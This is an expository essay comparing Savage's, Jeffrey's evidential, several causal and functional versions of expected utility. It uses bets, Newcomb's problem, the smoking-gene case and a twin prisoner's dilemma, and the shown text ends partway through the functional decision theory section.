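# Causal, evidential and other versions of expected utility, and whether their differences matter for betting puzzles

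## Bets, states and the formula that all versions share

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything relevant to the choice. Its central principle is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means she picks an act whose average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is at least as high as that of any other available act. The idea grew out of gambling, and Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654, in which the quantity to maximise was money. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replaced money with utility, and in the twentieth Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey turned the principle into a formal theory. Since about 1970 philosophers have disagreed over which probabilities to use in the average. Some use the probability of each outcome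 given that the agent has chosen the act, while others count only what the act would cause. Many of the cases they argue over are bets, although the two sides recommend the same choice for plenty of bets.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Wolfgang Schwarz opens his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with a chapter called *Modelling Rational Agents*, in which a hungry person finds a mushroom that may be a tasty paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. The acts are her options, eating it and leaving it. The states are the relevant ways the world may be. In one, the mushroom is a paddy straw, and in the other, it is a death cap. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as a good meal or death.

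Two sets of numbers complete the description. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true, and her credences in the states must add up to 1. A utility measures how much she wants an outcome. Her wants need not be selfish, and the outcome has to include everything she cares about. Schwarz fills in the mushroom case like this:

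| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Not eating comes to −1. She should leave the mushroom alone, even though it is probably a good one. (The word "expected" misleads a little, since nobody who eats the mushroom ends up with −19.2 of anything. The figure is an average.)

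The outcomes of a bet are sums of money, and money is not the same as utility. Michael Titelbaum, in a draft textbook chapter also titled *Decision Theory*, imagines someone stranded at night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers her a choice between $1 outright and $2.02 if a fair coin lands heads. The coin flip pays $1.01 on average, yet it would be sensible for her to take the dollar, because a second dollar would add so little utility. Such cases complicate discussions of probability, so we will assume, unless a case states otherwise, that utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Readers who find this unrealistic can treat the bets as paying in units of utility.

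### The common formula

Every version of expected utility that follows this pattern has the form

V(A) = Σₛ w(s, A) · u(A, s)

where the sum runs over all the states s. The term u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome of act A in state s. The term w(s, A) is the weight on state s when the agent evaluates act A. For any one act the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Nothing in the formula settles what the weights are. Thoma writes the weight as the probability of a state "given an act" and notes that theorists disagree mainly about whether to read that phrase causally or evidentially. Paul Weirich leaves the same gap in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where he writes "P(S if A)" and then asks what the "if" should mean.

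Savage's answer, from 1954, was the simplest available. His weight is the agent's plain credence in the state:

w(s, A) = P(s)

The act does not appear on the right-hand side, so every act gets the same weights. The mushroom calculation above worked this way. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then there are credences and utilities for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The proof relies on some large assumptions. One is that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. As Thoma remarks, this would include an act that makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

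Because the weights are the same for every act, Savage's version has a consequence that matters a good deal below. Suppose that act A has a better outcome than act B in every state. Subtract one expected utility from the other:

V(A) − V(B) = Σₛ P(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

Every bracket is positive, and the credences are never negative and add up to 1, so the total is positive and A has the higher expected utility. Decision theorists say that A dominates B, because A does better in every state. With Savage's weights, an agent who finds a dominant act can choose it without asking how likely any of the states is. If the weights could change from one act to the other, this subtraction would not work, because the two utilities in each bracket would no longer share a weight.

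### When to accept a bet

Take a bet on some proposition E. It wins the agent an amount g if E is true and loses her an amount l if E is false. If she declines, she gets 0 in either state, so declining has value 0 no matter how she weights the states. Write w for the weight on E when she evaluates accepting. Then

V(accept) = w · g − (1 − w) · l

This is greater than 0 when w · g + w · l > l, that is, when

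w > l / (g + l)

She should accept if the weight on E is above this threshold and decline if it is below. At the threshold, she may do either.

A bet that wins $15 or loses $10 has a threshold of 10/25, or 0.4. If the weight on E is 0.5, accepting is worth 7.50 − 5 = +$2.50. If the weight is 0.3, it is worth 4.50 − 7 = −$2.50. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a bet that wins $1,500 or loses $1,000 has the same threshold.

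Bookmakers and philosophers often describe such a bet by its price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, has the agent pay a price for a ticket that returns a stake if E is true and nothing otherwise. The price divided by the stake is the betting quotient. The bet above is a ticket that costs $10 and returns $25, so its betting quotient is 0.4, the same as the threshold. If the ticket returns $1, the highest price worth paying for it, in dollars, equals the weight on E.

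### The student who does not study

Savage's rule can lead to bad decisions. Weirich's encyclopedia entry begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so it is better not to study whatever happens.

Schwarz works through the student's problem in a later chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, with these utilities:

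| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns. If passing has the same credence p whether or not the student studies, Savage's formula puts not studying ahead by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4. But the student is 90 per cent confident of passing if he studies and only 20 per cent confident if he doesn't. With those weights, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

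The student's arithmetic in the dominance argument was correct, but he wrongly treated passing as already fixed when he compared the two acts. Savage knew about this problem, and Thoma reports his remedy, which is that the agent must describe the states so that they do not depend on the act. For the student, the three states could be that he would pass either way, that he would pass only if he studied, and that he would fail either way. (This leaves out the odd possibility that studying would make him fail.) Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these states match the figures above. Savage's formula then gives studying 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. The dominance argument no longer works, because studying is the better act in the state where he would pass only if he studied.

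Jeffrey preferred to leave the states as they were and let the weights vary with the act. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* explains that he worried an agent may not always be able to find states that are independent of the acts. He also had an example that is harder to dismiss than the student. A country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and knows that its rival will do the same as it does. Both war and peace are worse with the weapons than without them, peace because accidents can happen, so disarming dominates. Someone who believes in deterrence will reject this argument, because she thinks that arming makes war much less likely. Titelbaum gives war a probability of 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms, with utilities of −100 for armed war, 0 for armed peace, −50 for unarmed war and 50 for unarmed peace. Arming then scores −10 and disarming −30. The dominance argument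 works only if the states are independent of the acts, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they are in this case.

### What "independent" means

The word has at least three senses, which Schwarz separates.

A state is *logically* independent of an act if the state can hold or fail to hold whether or not the act is performed. Passing is logically independent of studying, since students who don't study sometimes pass and students who do sometimes fail. So logical independence is too weak to justify the student's argument.

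A state s is *evidentially* independent of an act A if P(s | A) = P(s), meaning that performing A would not change the agent's credence in s. Here P(s | A) is her credence in s conditional on A, which equals P(s and A) / P(A) whenever P(A) is above 0.

A state is *causally* independent of an act if performing the act has no influence on whether the state obtains.

Passing the exam fails the last two tests, which is why everyone agrees about the student. But the tests can give different results. Weirich gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence that the next will land heads but has no effect on it. An act can be related to a state in the same way. In Titelbaum's example, a drinker's ordering a third cocktail is evidence that he has an addictive personality, but does not give him one. His personality therefore counts as independent of his order if the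 requirement is causal independence, but not if it is evidential independence. According to Schwarz, evidential and causal decision theory differ over which requirement to use, and each camp accuses the other of a mistake much like the student's.

### Dutch books, and why the puzzles are bets

Philosophers first took an interest in bets as a way to measure belief. Schwarz compares the method to weighing. We offer someone a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, vary the price until she is indifferent between buying and selling, and infer her credence in rain from that price. Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and de Finetti then used betting prices to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Their argument relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee her a loss.

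*Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the simplest case. An agent has credence 0.51 in a proposition and also 0.51 in its negation, so she will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. The two tickets cost her $1.02 and exactly one will pay, so she loses two cents whatever happens. *Probabilism*, another chapter of Schwarz's book, has a case that shows more clearly what is wrong with such an agent. Her credences are 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B, and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. She buys £1 tickets on A and on B for 60p in all, and sells a £1 ticket on "A or B" for 50p. She loses 10p because the two tickets she bought are together equivalent to the one she sold, and she has priced them differently.

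An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability will not accept a finite set of bets that loses money in every state. Each bet she accepts has an expected payoff of zero or more by her credences. The expected payoff of the whole set is the sum of these, so it is also zero or more, whereas a set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff.

Hardly anyone meets a bookmaker who looks for incoherent credences, and an agent who did meet one could refuse to bet. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, raises this and other objections to reading the arguments as literal warnings about losing money. Ramsey and de Finetti understood incoherent credences as a kind of inconsistency, with the lost money only a symptom. Hájek also questions the step from single bets to the set. He imagines being confident both that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood,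 when he knows that she hates him to bet on politics. Betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood, so he cannot simply add up what each bet was worth to him alone.

Bets are also useful in disputes about expected utility because their payoffs are explicit and the acts are few, so the weights are almost the only thing to argue about. Weights on opposite sides of the threshold lead to different conclusions about what the agent should do. If a rule leads her into a sure loss, that looks like a strong objection to the rule.

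However, placing a bet can itself bear on whether the proposition is true. Schwarz is quite confident that he will buy no bets today. Suppose someone offers him, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if he buys no bets today. The threshold is 0.1 and his plain credence is close to 1, so if he applies Savage's weight without checking for independence, he will buy the ticket. Buying it makes the proposition false, so he loses 10p. Hájek lists this sort of connection between a proposition and placing a bet on it among the reasons why a person's betting price may differ from her credence.

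Most bets are unlike that one. Someone who bets on a coin toss, for example, does not affect the coin and learns nothing about it from having bet. For the bet that wins $15 or loses $10, two versions of expected utility recommend opposite choices only if one gives E a weight above 0.4 and the other gives it a weight below 0.4.

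## Evidential and causal expected utility

Richard Jeffrey's weight on a state is the agent's credence in that state conditional on the act:

w(s, A) = P(s | A)

With this weight, the common formula becomes evidential expected utility:

V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

The student used weights of this kind when he compared a 90 per cent chance of passing with a 20 per cent chance. An agent who learns E and nothing else should change her credence in s to the conditional credence P(s | E). Jeffrey's formula therefore measures how well she would expect things to go if she learned that she was going to perform A, which philosophers call the news value of the act. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, contrasts learning something with bringing it about. Learning that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex gives a person evidence that she is rich, but bringing it about that she owns a Rolex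 makes her poorer.

### The choice of states does not matter

With Savage's formula, the agent has to choose her states carefully. With Jeffrey's she doesn't, and a little algebra shows why. Take possible worlds, which are possibilities specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and let u(x) be the utility of world x. The news value of a proposition X is the average utility of the worlds where X is true:

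V(X) = Σₓ P(x | X) · u(x)

Now divide the worlds into states in any way at all, so long as each world belongs to exactly one state. If x is a world in state s where the agent performs A, then P(x | A) = P(s | A) · P(x | A and s). Grouping the worlds by state gives

V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · V(A and s)

The right-hand side is the same average over the same worlds, whichever states the agent started with. (States that A rules out get a weight of zero and drop out.)

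In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz points out that the agent can therefore use the outcomes themselves as her states. He imagines a choice between £10 for sure and a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody flips the coin if she takes the £10, so "heads" and "tails" are awkward states. Using the outcomes instead, she values the sure money at 10 and the flip at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 10.

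For evidentialists, another advantage of the formula is that it does not mention causes. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy, and many philosophers since have found the notion obscure. Conditional credence, by contrast, has an exact definition. If Jeffrey's formula always gave the right answer, decision theory would not need an account of causation.

### Newcomb's problem

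The best-known challenge to the formula is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

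| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let r be the agent's credence that the predictor was right, and suppose that it is the same whichever option she takes. The evidential expected utilities are then

V(one box) = r · 1,000,000

V(both) = (1 − r) · 1,001,000 + r · 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. At 95 per cent accuracy, the expected values are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

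A causal theorist starts from the fact that the choice cannot affect what is in the box. Let q be the agent's plain credence that the million is there. She should use q for both acts:

V(one box) = q · 1,000,000

V(both) = q · 1,001,000 + (1 − q) · 1,000 = q · 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q, and this result does not depend on r. Some philosophers make an exception for a perfect predictor, arguing that the agent is then choosing between a million and a thousand. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weirich sides with Howard Sobel, who rejects the exception. Someone who takes one box and finds the million could still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

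### Dominance, and the friend who knows

The shortest argument for two-boxing is that it dominates, since the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes whatever the opaque one contains. An evidentialist can reply that this repeats the student's mistake, because the states here are not evidentially independent of the acts. The causal theorist can answer that the student went wrong because studying would have helped him pass, whereas nothing the agent does now will help to put a million dollars in the box.

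Schwarz gives a more persuasive version of the same idea. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which option would pay more. The friend will signal to take both whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal, or even if she has no such friend.

Evidentialists agree that an agent who has seen inside the box should take both boxes, since her choice is then no longer evidence about what it contains. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells describes a version in which the agent may either look inside for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist foresees that she would two-box after looking, which would be evidence that the box is empty. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxing without looking has an evidential value of $900,000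 and two-boxing has $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells finds this strange, but he concedes that evidentialists still end up richer on average than causal theorists, even after paying the fee.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

That concession points to the main argument for one-boxing. Wells imagines Eva, who one-boxes every month, and Casey, who two-boxes every month. Both forget earlier rounds and believe each time that they are choosing only once. Eva nearly always makes a million, while Casey nearly always makes a thousand. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, Eva appears to be doing something right.

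The argument should not be stated as a claim about expected returns, because "expected return" would have to mean the evidential average, which the causal theorist rejects as a guide to choice. Wells restates it as an inference to the best explanation, in which Eva is richer because she chooses rationally and Casey does not. He then describes a parallel case in which an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed agents happen to take one box, and green-eyed agents happen to take both. The blue-eyed agents leave $1,000 behind every month but still get rich, because they are lucky enough to face full boxes. On this view, Eva too is rich because she keeps facing full boxes. Schwarz makes the same reply by pointing out that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich.

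Wells mentions in a note that the two cases differ. An agent who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about them from her choice, so even Jeffrey's formula recommends two-boxing in the eye-colour case. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence of what the boxes contain. Still, the comparison shows that unequal opportunities can produce a gap in wealth, and Eva and Casey do have unequal opportunities.

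Wells then constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether she will buy it. He turns a light on if the box holds the check and he forecast that she would take it for free. He leaves the light off if the box holds the invoice and he forecast that she would buy it. In the remaining cases, he tosses a second coin to decide whether to turn it on. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

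Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box would be conclusive evidence of the check, for a net gain of $3,000, while taking it for free has an evidential value of about $2,667. If the light is off, buying the box has an evidential value of about −$3,667, and taking it for free −$4,000. So an evidentialist who has seen the light buys a box that she could have had for nothing, whether the light is on or off. To avoid this, she pays the $2,000, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Because a coin toss fixed the contents for both of them, an evidentialist cannot blame the gap on what the boxes contained.

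Causal theorists can also accept part of the appeal of one-boxing. Weirich notes that someone who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to become someone who one-boxes, since her disposition will affect the prediction. Once she faces the boxes, it is too late to change the prediction, and on the causal view taking both is the better act. Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

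### Causal weights from counterfactuals

The causal weight was easy to find in Newcomb's problem because the agent plainly couldn't influence the state. Causal theorists need a general formula for cases like the student's, where this isn't so plain. They have proposed several, most of which rely on a distinction between two ways of supposing something.

Schwarz illustrates two kinds of supposition with Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. If the attempt *did* succeed in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using the weapons, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never used them. If the attempt *had* succeeded, he would probably have used them. In the first kind of supposition, we add a proposition to what we already believe, which we can represent with conditional credence. In the second kind, called subjunctive or counterfactual, we change the course of events at one point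 and consider what would have followed.

Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to David Lewis in 1972 that decision theory should use the counterfactual kind. His weight is

w(s, A) = P(A □→ s)

where A □→ s means "if the agent were to perform A, s would obtain". On Stalnaker's account this is true when s holds in the nearest world where she performs A, which is the one most like the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, "if I were to take one box, it would contain the million" is true exactly when the million is already there. The same goes for "if I were to take both", so both acts get the weight q. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. They kept the word "value" for Jeffrey's quantity and used "utility" for the new one, which they took to measure how effective an act is at achieving the agent's goals.

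Ordinary counterfactuals can be ambiguous, however. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who has two-boxed against a perfect predictor and received $1,000. It can sound true that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million dollars, but also that the opaque box would still have been empty and she would have nothing. Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences, because the first would make the formula favour one-boxing.

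Gallow uses a bet to show another difficulty. Someone offers the agent a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If she buys it, she will lose either $99 or $100. But if she doesn't buy it and nobody tosses the coin, it may be true neither that the coin would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. Suppose that neither counterfactual is true in any world. Both then have a credence of 0, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0, the same as declining. The formula would therefore permit her to buy the ticket.

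### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version, from 1981, avoids this. A dependency hypothesis is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. Exactly one is true, and which one it is does not depend on what she does. Lewis takes her plain credence in each hypothesis K as the weight:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A and K)

In effect, he returns to Savage's formula, with dependency hypotheses as the states. He calculates V(A and K), the value of the act if K is true, in Jeffrey's way, which is harmless because once K is given, the act cannot be evidence about which hypothesis is true.

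For Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses. According to K₁ the million is in the box, so the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. According to K₀ the box is empty, and she would get nothing or $1,000. Suppose that she thinks the predictor is 95 per cent accurate and is 30 per cent confident that she will one-box. Her credence in K₁ is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, and

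V(one box) = 0.32 × 1,000,000 + 0.68 × 0 = 320,000

V(both) = 0.32 × 1,001,000 + 0.68 × 1,000 = 321,000

Her credence in K₁ conditional on one-boxing is 0.95. If she replaced 0.32 with 0.95 in the first line and with 0.05 in the second, she would get Jeffrey's figures again.

Lewis deals with coins by letting a dependency hypothesis specify objective chances, which are physical probabilities such as a fair coin's one-half chance of heads. For the $100 ticket, the relevant hypothesis is that if the agent bought it, she would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100. The ticket therefore has an expected utility of −99.5, and she should decline it.

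Brian Skyrms arrived at a similar formula without starting from counterfactuals. He separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those she may influence, C:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K and A) · u(A, C, K)

Suppose that the student's exam is either easy or hard, that he gives each a credence of 0.5, and that studying has no effect on which it is. On an easy exam, he is certain to pass if he studies and has a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. On a hard exam, his chances are 0.8 and 0.1. His average chance of passing is therefore 0.9 if he studies and 0.2 if he doesn't. Those are the weights he began with, so he should study according to both Skyrms's formula and Jeffrey's.

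### Imaging and intervention

Sobel and James Joyce built causal expected utility on an operation called imaging. To condition on an act, the agent discards all the worlds where she does not perform it and scales up the credences of the rest in proportion. To image on the act, she moves the credence of each discarded world to the nearest world, or worlds, where she does perform it. In symbols,

w(s, A) = Pᴬ(s) = Σₓ P(x) · xᴬ(s)

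where xᴬ(s) is the share of world x's credence that goes to worlds where s is true. For the agent who is 30 per cent confident that she will one-box, the two operations give these results:

| | Credence now | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, million there | 0.285 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| One-box, empty | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Two-box, million there | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
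| Two-box, empty | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |

The most likely world at the start, with credence 0.665, is the one where she two-boxes and the opaque box is empty. In the nearest one-boxing world the box is still empty, so imaging moves the 0.665 there, while conditioning discards it. If there are several nearest worlds, as with an untossed coin, imaging divides the credence among them.

A more recent version comes from the study of causal models, which represent causes and effects as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Its weight is

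w(s, A) = P(s | do(A))

where do(A) stands for an intervention that makes the agent perform A. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains that intervening on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes and forces it to take a particular value. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor scanned the agent's brain. One chain of arrows runs from her brain state to the prediction and on to the contents of the box, and a separate arrow runs from her brain state to her choice. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow that leads into it. Her choice is then no longer evidence about her brain state, so the weight on the million is 0.32 for both acts.

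### Where the causal formulas differ

Lewis thought that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz (2009) quotes this remark in *Letters from Long Ago* but disagrees. Like Lewis, Armendt saw the versions of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel as alike in spirit, but he thought their differences were philosophically significant. All the formulas above favour two-boxing, and Gallow works out conditions under which several of them must agree in general.

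In the simplest case, there is always a definite fact about which outcome an act would have, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Stalnaker's formula and Lewis's then assign every act the same value. If only the chances are definite, Stalnaker's formula can fail, as it did with the $100 ticket, but the formulas of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce still agree in most cases. Joyce doubted that even the chances are always definite. He thought, for example, that there is no particular chance it would be reasonable to assign to a child someone never had growing up to be a dentist. Lewis's formula can't be applied here if his hypotheses must specify chances. Joyce's imaging can still assign a weight, because he requires only that it stay within the limits set by any definite chances.

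Rabinowicz describes a case in which Lewis and Sobel disagree even though the chances are definite. The agent is certain that her act would start a process with an even chance of producing some outcome, but she has a hunch that the outcome will occur if she acts. In a betting version of the case, a machine tosses a fair coin if the agent accepts, and she wins $10 on heads or loses $12 on tails. The bet has positive expected value only if the probability of heads used to evaluate it is above 12/22, or about 0.545. She is certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, yet her credence in heads conditional on accepting is 0.6. Lewis's formula uses her credence, which makes the bet worth 6 − 4.80 = $1.20, while Sobel's uses the chance, which makes it worth 5 − 6 = −$1.

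Rabinowicz argued that Lewis could not simply dismiss such a hunch as irrational, because Lewis wanted decision theory to advise agents on the basis of the beliefs they actually have, reasonable or not. Lewis replied that he did not mean to dismiss premonitions on that ground. He had already called such cases more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, the theories of Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern, which both use interventions, also differ from orthodox causal theory only when the agent has foreknowledge. The paper defends the orthodox theory and argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for it.

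Lewis's formula also has a gap, because V(A and K) is undefined if the agent is certain that some hypothesis K and some act A will not both hold. Lewis answered that nobody should be so certain, since it would amount to a resolve never to change one's mind. Deterministic laws of nature raise further difficulties for several of the formulas. Fusco regards it as an open question whether imaging and intervention always give the same weights.

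### Is "causal" the right word?

Since most of these formulas rely on counterfactuals, Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and improves on it. Gallow replies that it is the most popular form of causal decision theory.

In one of Hedden's examples, an agent wants a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws too, her rock will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break anyway, so she has no reason to throw. Every published version of causal decision theory implies that she shouldn't. Hedden objects that this does not fit the theory's guiding idea, that agents should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

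Gallow answers by distinguishing two causal relations. One holds between particular events, such as a throw and a breakage, and is important for blame. The other is influence, which holds when something depends on what the agent does. Whether she throws has no influence on whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory were concerned with influence, though he admits that Lewis and Skyrms both began papers with loose talk about what acts cause. He also thinks the founders kept the word "causal" so that people with different accounts of causation could accept the theory.

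Hedden also describes someone who wants to go for a walk for its own sake. An act does not cause itself, so he suspects that a causal theory must leave out the value of walking. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula includes it, because the outcome of an act includes the act. Suppose that she also cares whether dinner ends with cake or with jello, which the walk cannot affect, and gives each a credence of 0.5. If walking followed by cake is worth 4, walking followed by jello 2, staying in followed by cake 2 and staying in followed by jello 0, then walking has an expected utility of 3 and staying in has 1. (Hedden's remaining objection concerns a bet about deterministic laws.)

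Gallow seems to have the stronger case, and little of substance remains in dispute after his replies. Hedden prefers the formula of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. Hedden and Lewis disagree about whether an act's possible outcomes can have definite chances when there is no definite fact about which of them the act would lead to. This disagreement matters for the choice between Lewis's formula and Joyce's, but it does not make counterfactual theory a rival to causal theory.

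### Can evidential theory imitate causal theory?

Some evidentialists accept the causal theorist's judgement about many cases and argue that Jeffrey's formula, properly applied, agrees with it. They have mostly discussed a medical example. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The suggestion was false, but suppose that someone believes it. Schwarz gives her these utilities:

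| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns, and she is sure that it has no effect on whether she gets cancer. But if her credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on not smoking, the evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. If she maximized evidential expected utility, she would give up a pleasure only to avoid evidence that she will get cancer.

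Ellery Eells's reply is known as the tickle defence. The gene is supposed to make people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can usually tell whether she wants to. Once she has noticed whether she feels this desire, the "tickle", smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. Suppose she feels the desire and her credence in cancer rises to 0.8. It stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −7 and not smoking is worth −8. If she feels no desire and her credence is 0.2, the values are −1 and −2. In both cases Jeffrey's formula favours smoking, as the causal formulas do.

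Vassend describes the general strategy in causal terms. The gene is a confounder, a common cause that makes smoking and cancer correlate although neither affects the other. If we hold fixed the gene, or the tickle between the gene and the smoking, the correlation disappears. A sophisticated evidentialist uses credences that hold such factors fixed, whether or not she thinks of them as causes. Jeffrey's later requirement of ratifiability, under which agents condition on having decided on an option, is a similar attempt.

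The defence works only if the agent can notice the relevant factor. If a gene led people to smoke without affecting any desire they were aware of, the correlation would remain. The defence is also hard to apply to Newcomb's problem if we stipulate that the predictor remains reliable given everything the agent knows about herself, including her inclinations. Eells and others have still tried to reconcile evidential theory with two-boxing, and Joyce has criticised their attempts.

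Vassend's own argument, published in the journal *Ergo*, concerns situations in which the best act is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. It does not involve predictors or common causes. He claims that evidential theory cannot represent these situations properly, because it never ranks an act as best if the agent believes the act has no influence on the desired outcome. He argues that causal theory can represent them, and that holding confounders fixed does not help evidential theory do so.

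Vassend is mainly concerned with how agents reason towards a choice. An evidentialist might therefore answer that her theory takes an agent's conditional credences as given, wherever they come from. Vassend rejects this answer because, he says, the two theories would no longer differ if both sides could justify their probabilities in any way they liked. He adds that agents often lack precise probabilities, and that a theory of rational action ought to capture why one act is better than another. These points count against the claim that evidential theory can reproduce all of causal reasoning. They have less force when a puzzle states the agent's conditional credences, as puzzles about bets usually do, because she can then apply Jeffrey's formula directly.

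## Other versions and what each one changes

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in how they weight each state. Later proposals change other parts of the calculation, such as what the agent evaluates, when she may act on the result, where the probabilities come from and how she adds up the utilities.

### Evaluating the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The agent's payoffs are:

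| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box. A causal theorist therefore defects, as does her twin, and each gets $1,000. An evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin will too.

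A functional theorist also cooperates, but for a different reason. She thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. Her twin runs the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet anyone who sees one of them display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. The functional theorist therefore asks what would happen if her function returned "cooperate", and what would happen if it returned "defect". Her weight is

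w(s, A) = P(s | do(F = A))

where F is the output of her decision function. An intervention on her act alone would leave her twin's act as it was. An intervention on F changes everything that depends on F, including what her twin does and what an accurate predictor forecasts. The weight on "twin cooperates" is 1 if F is "cooperate" and 0 if F is "defect", so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

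The functional theorist sometimes disagrees with the evidential theorist. For example, if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the functional theorist smokes, because the gene involves no prediction of her choice and whether she has it does not depend on what her decision function F returns.

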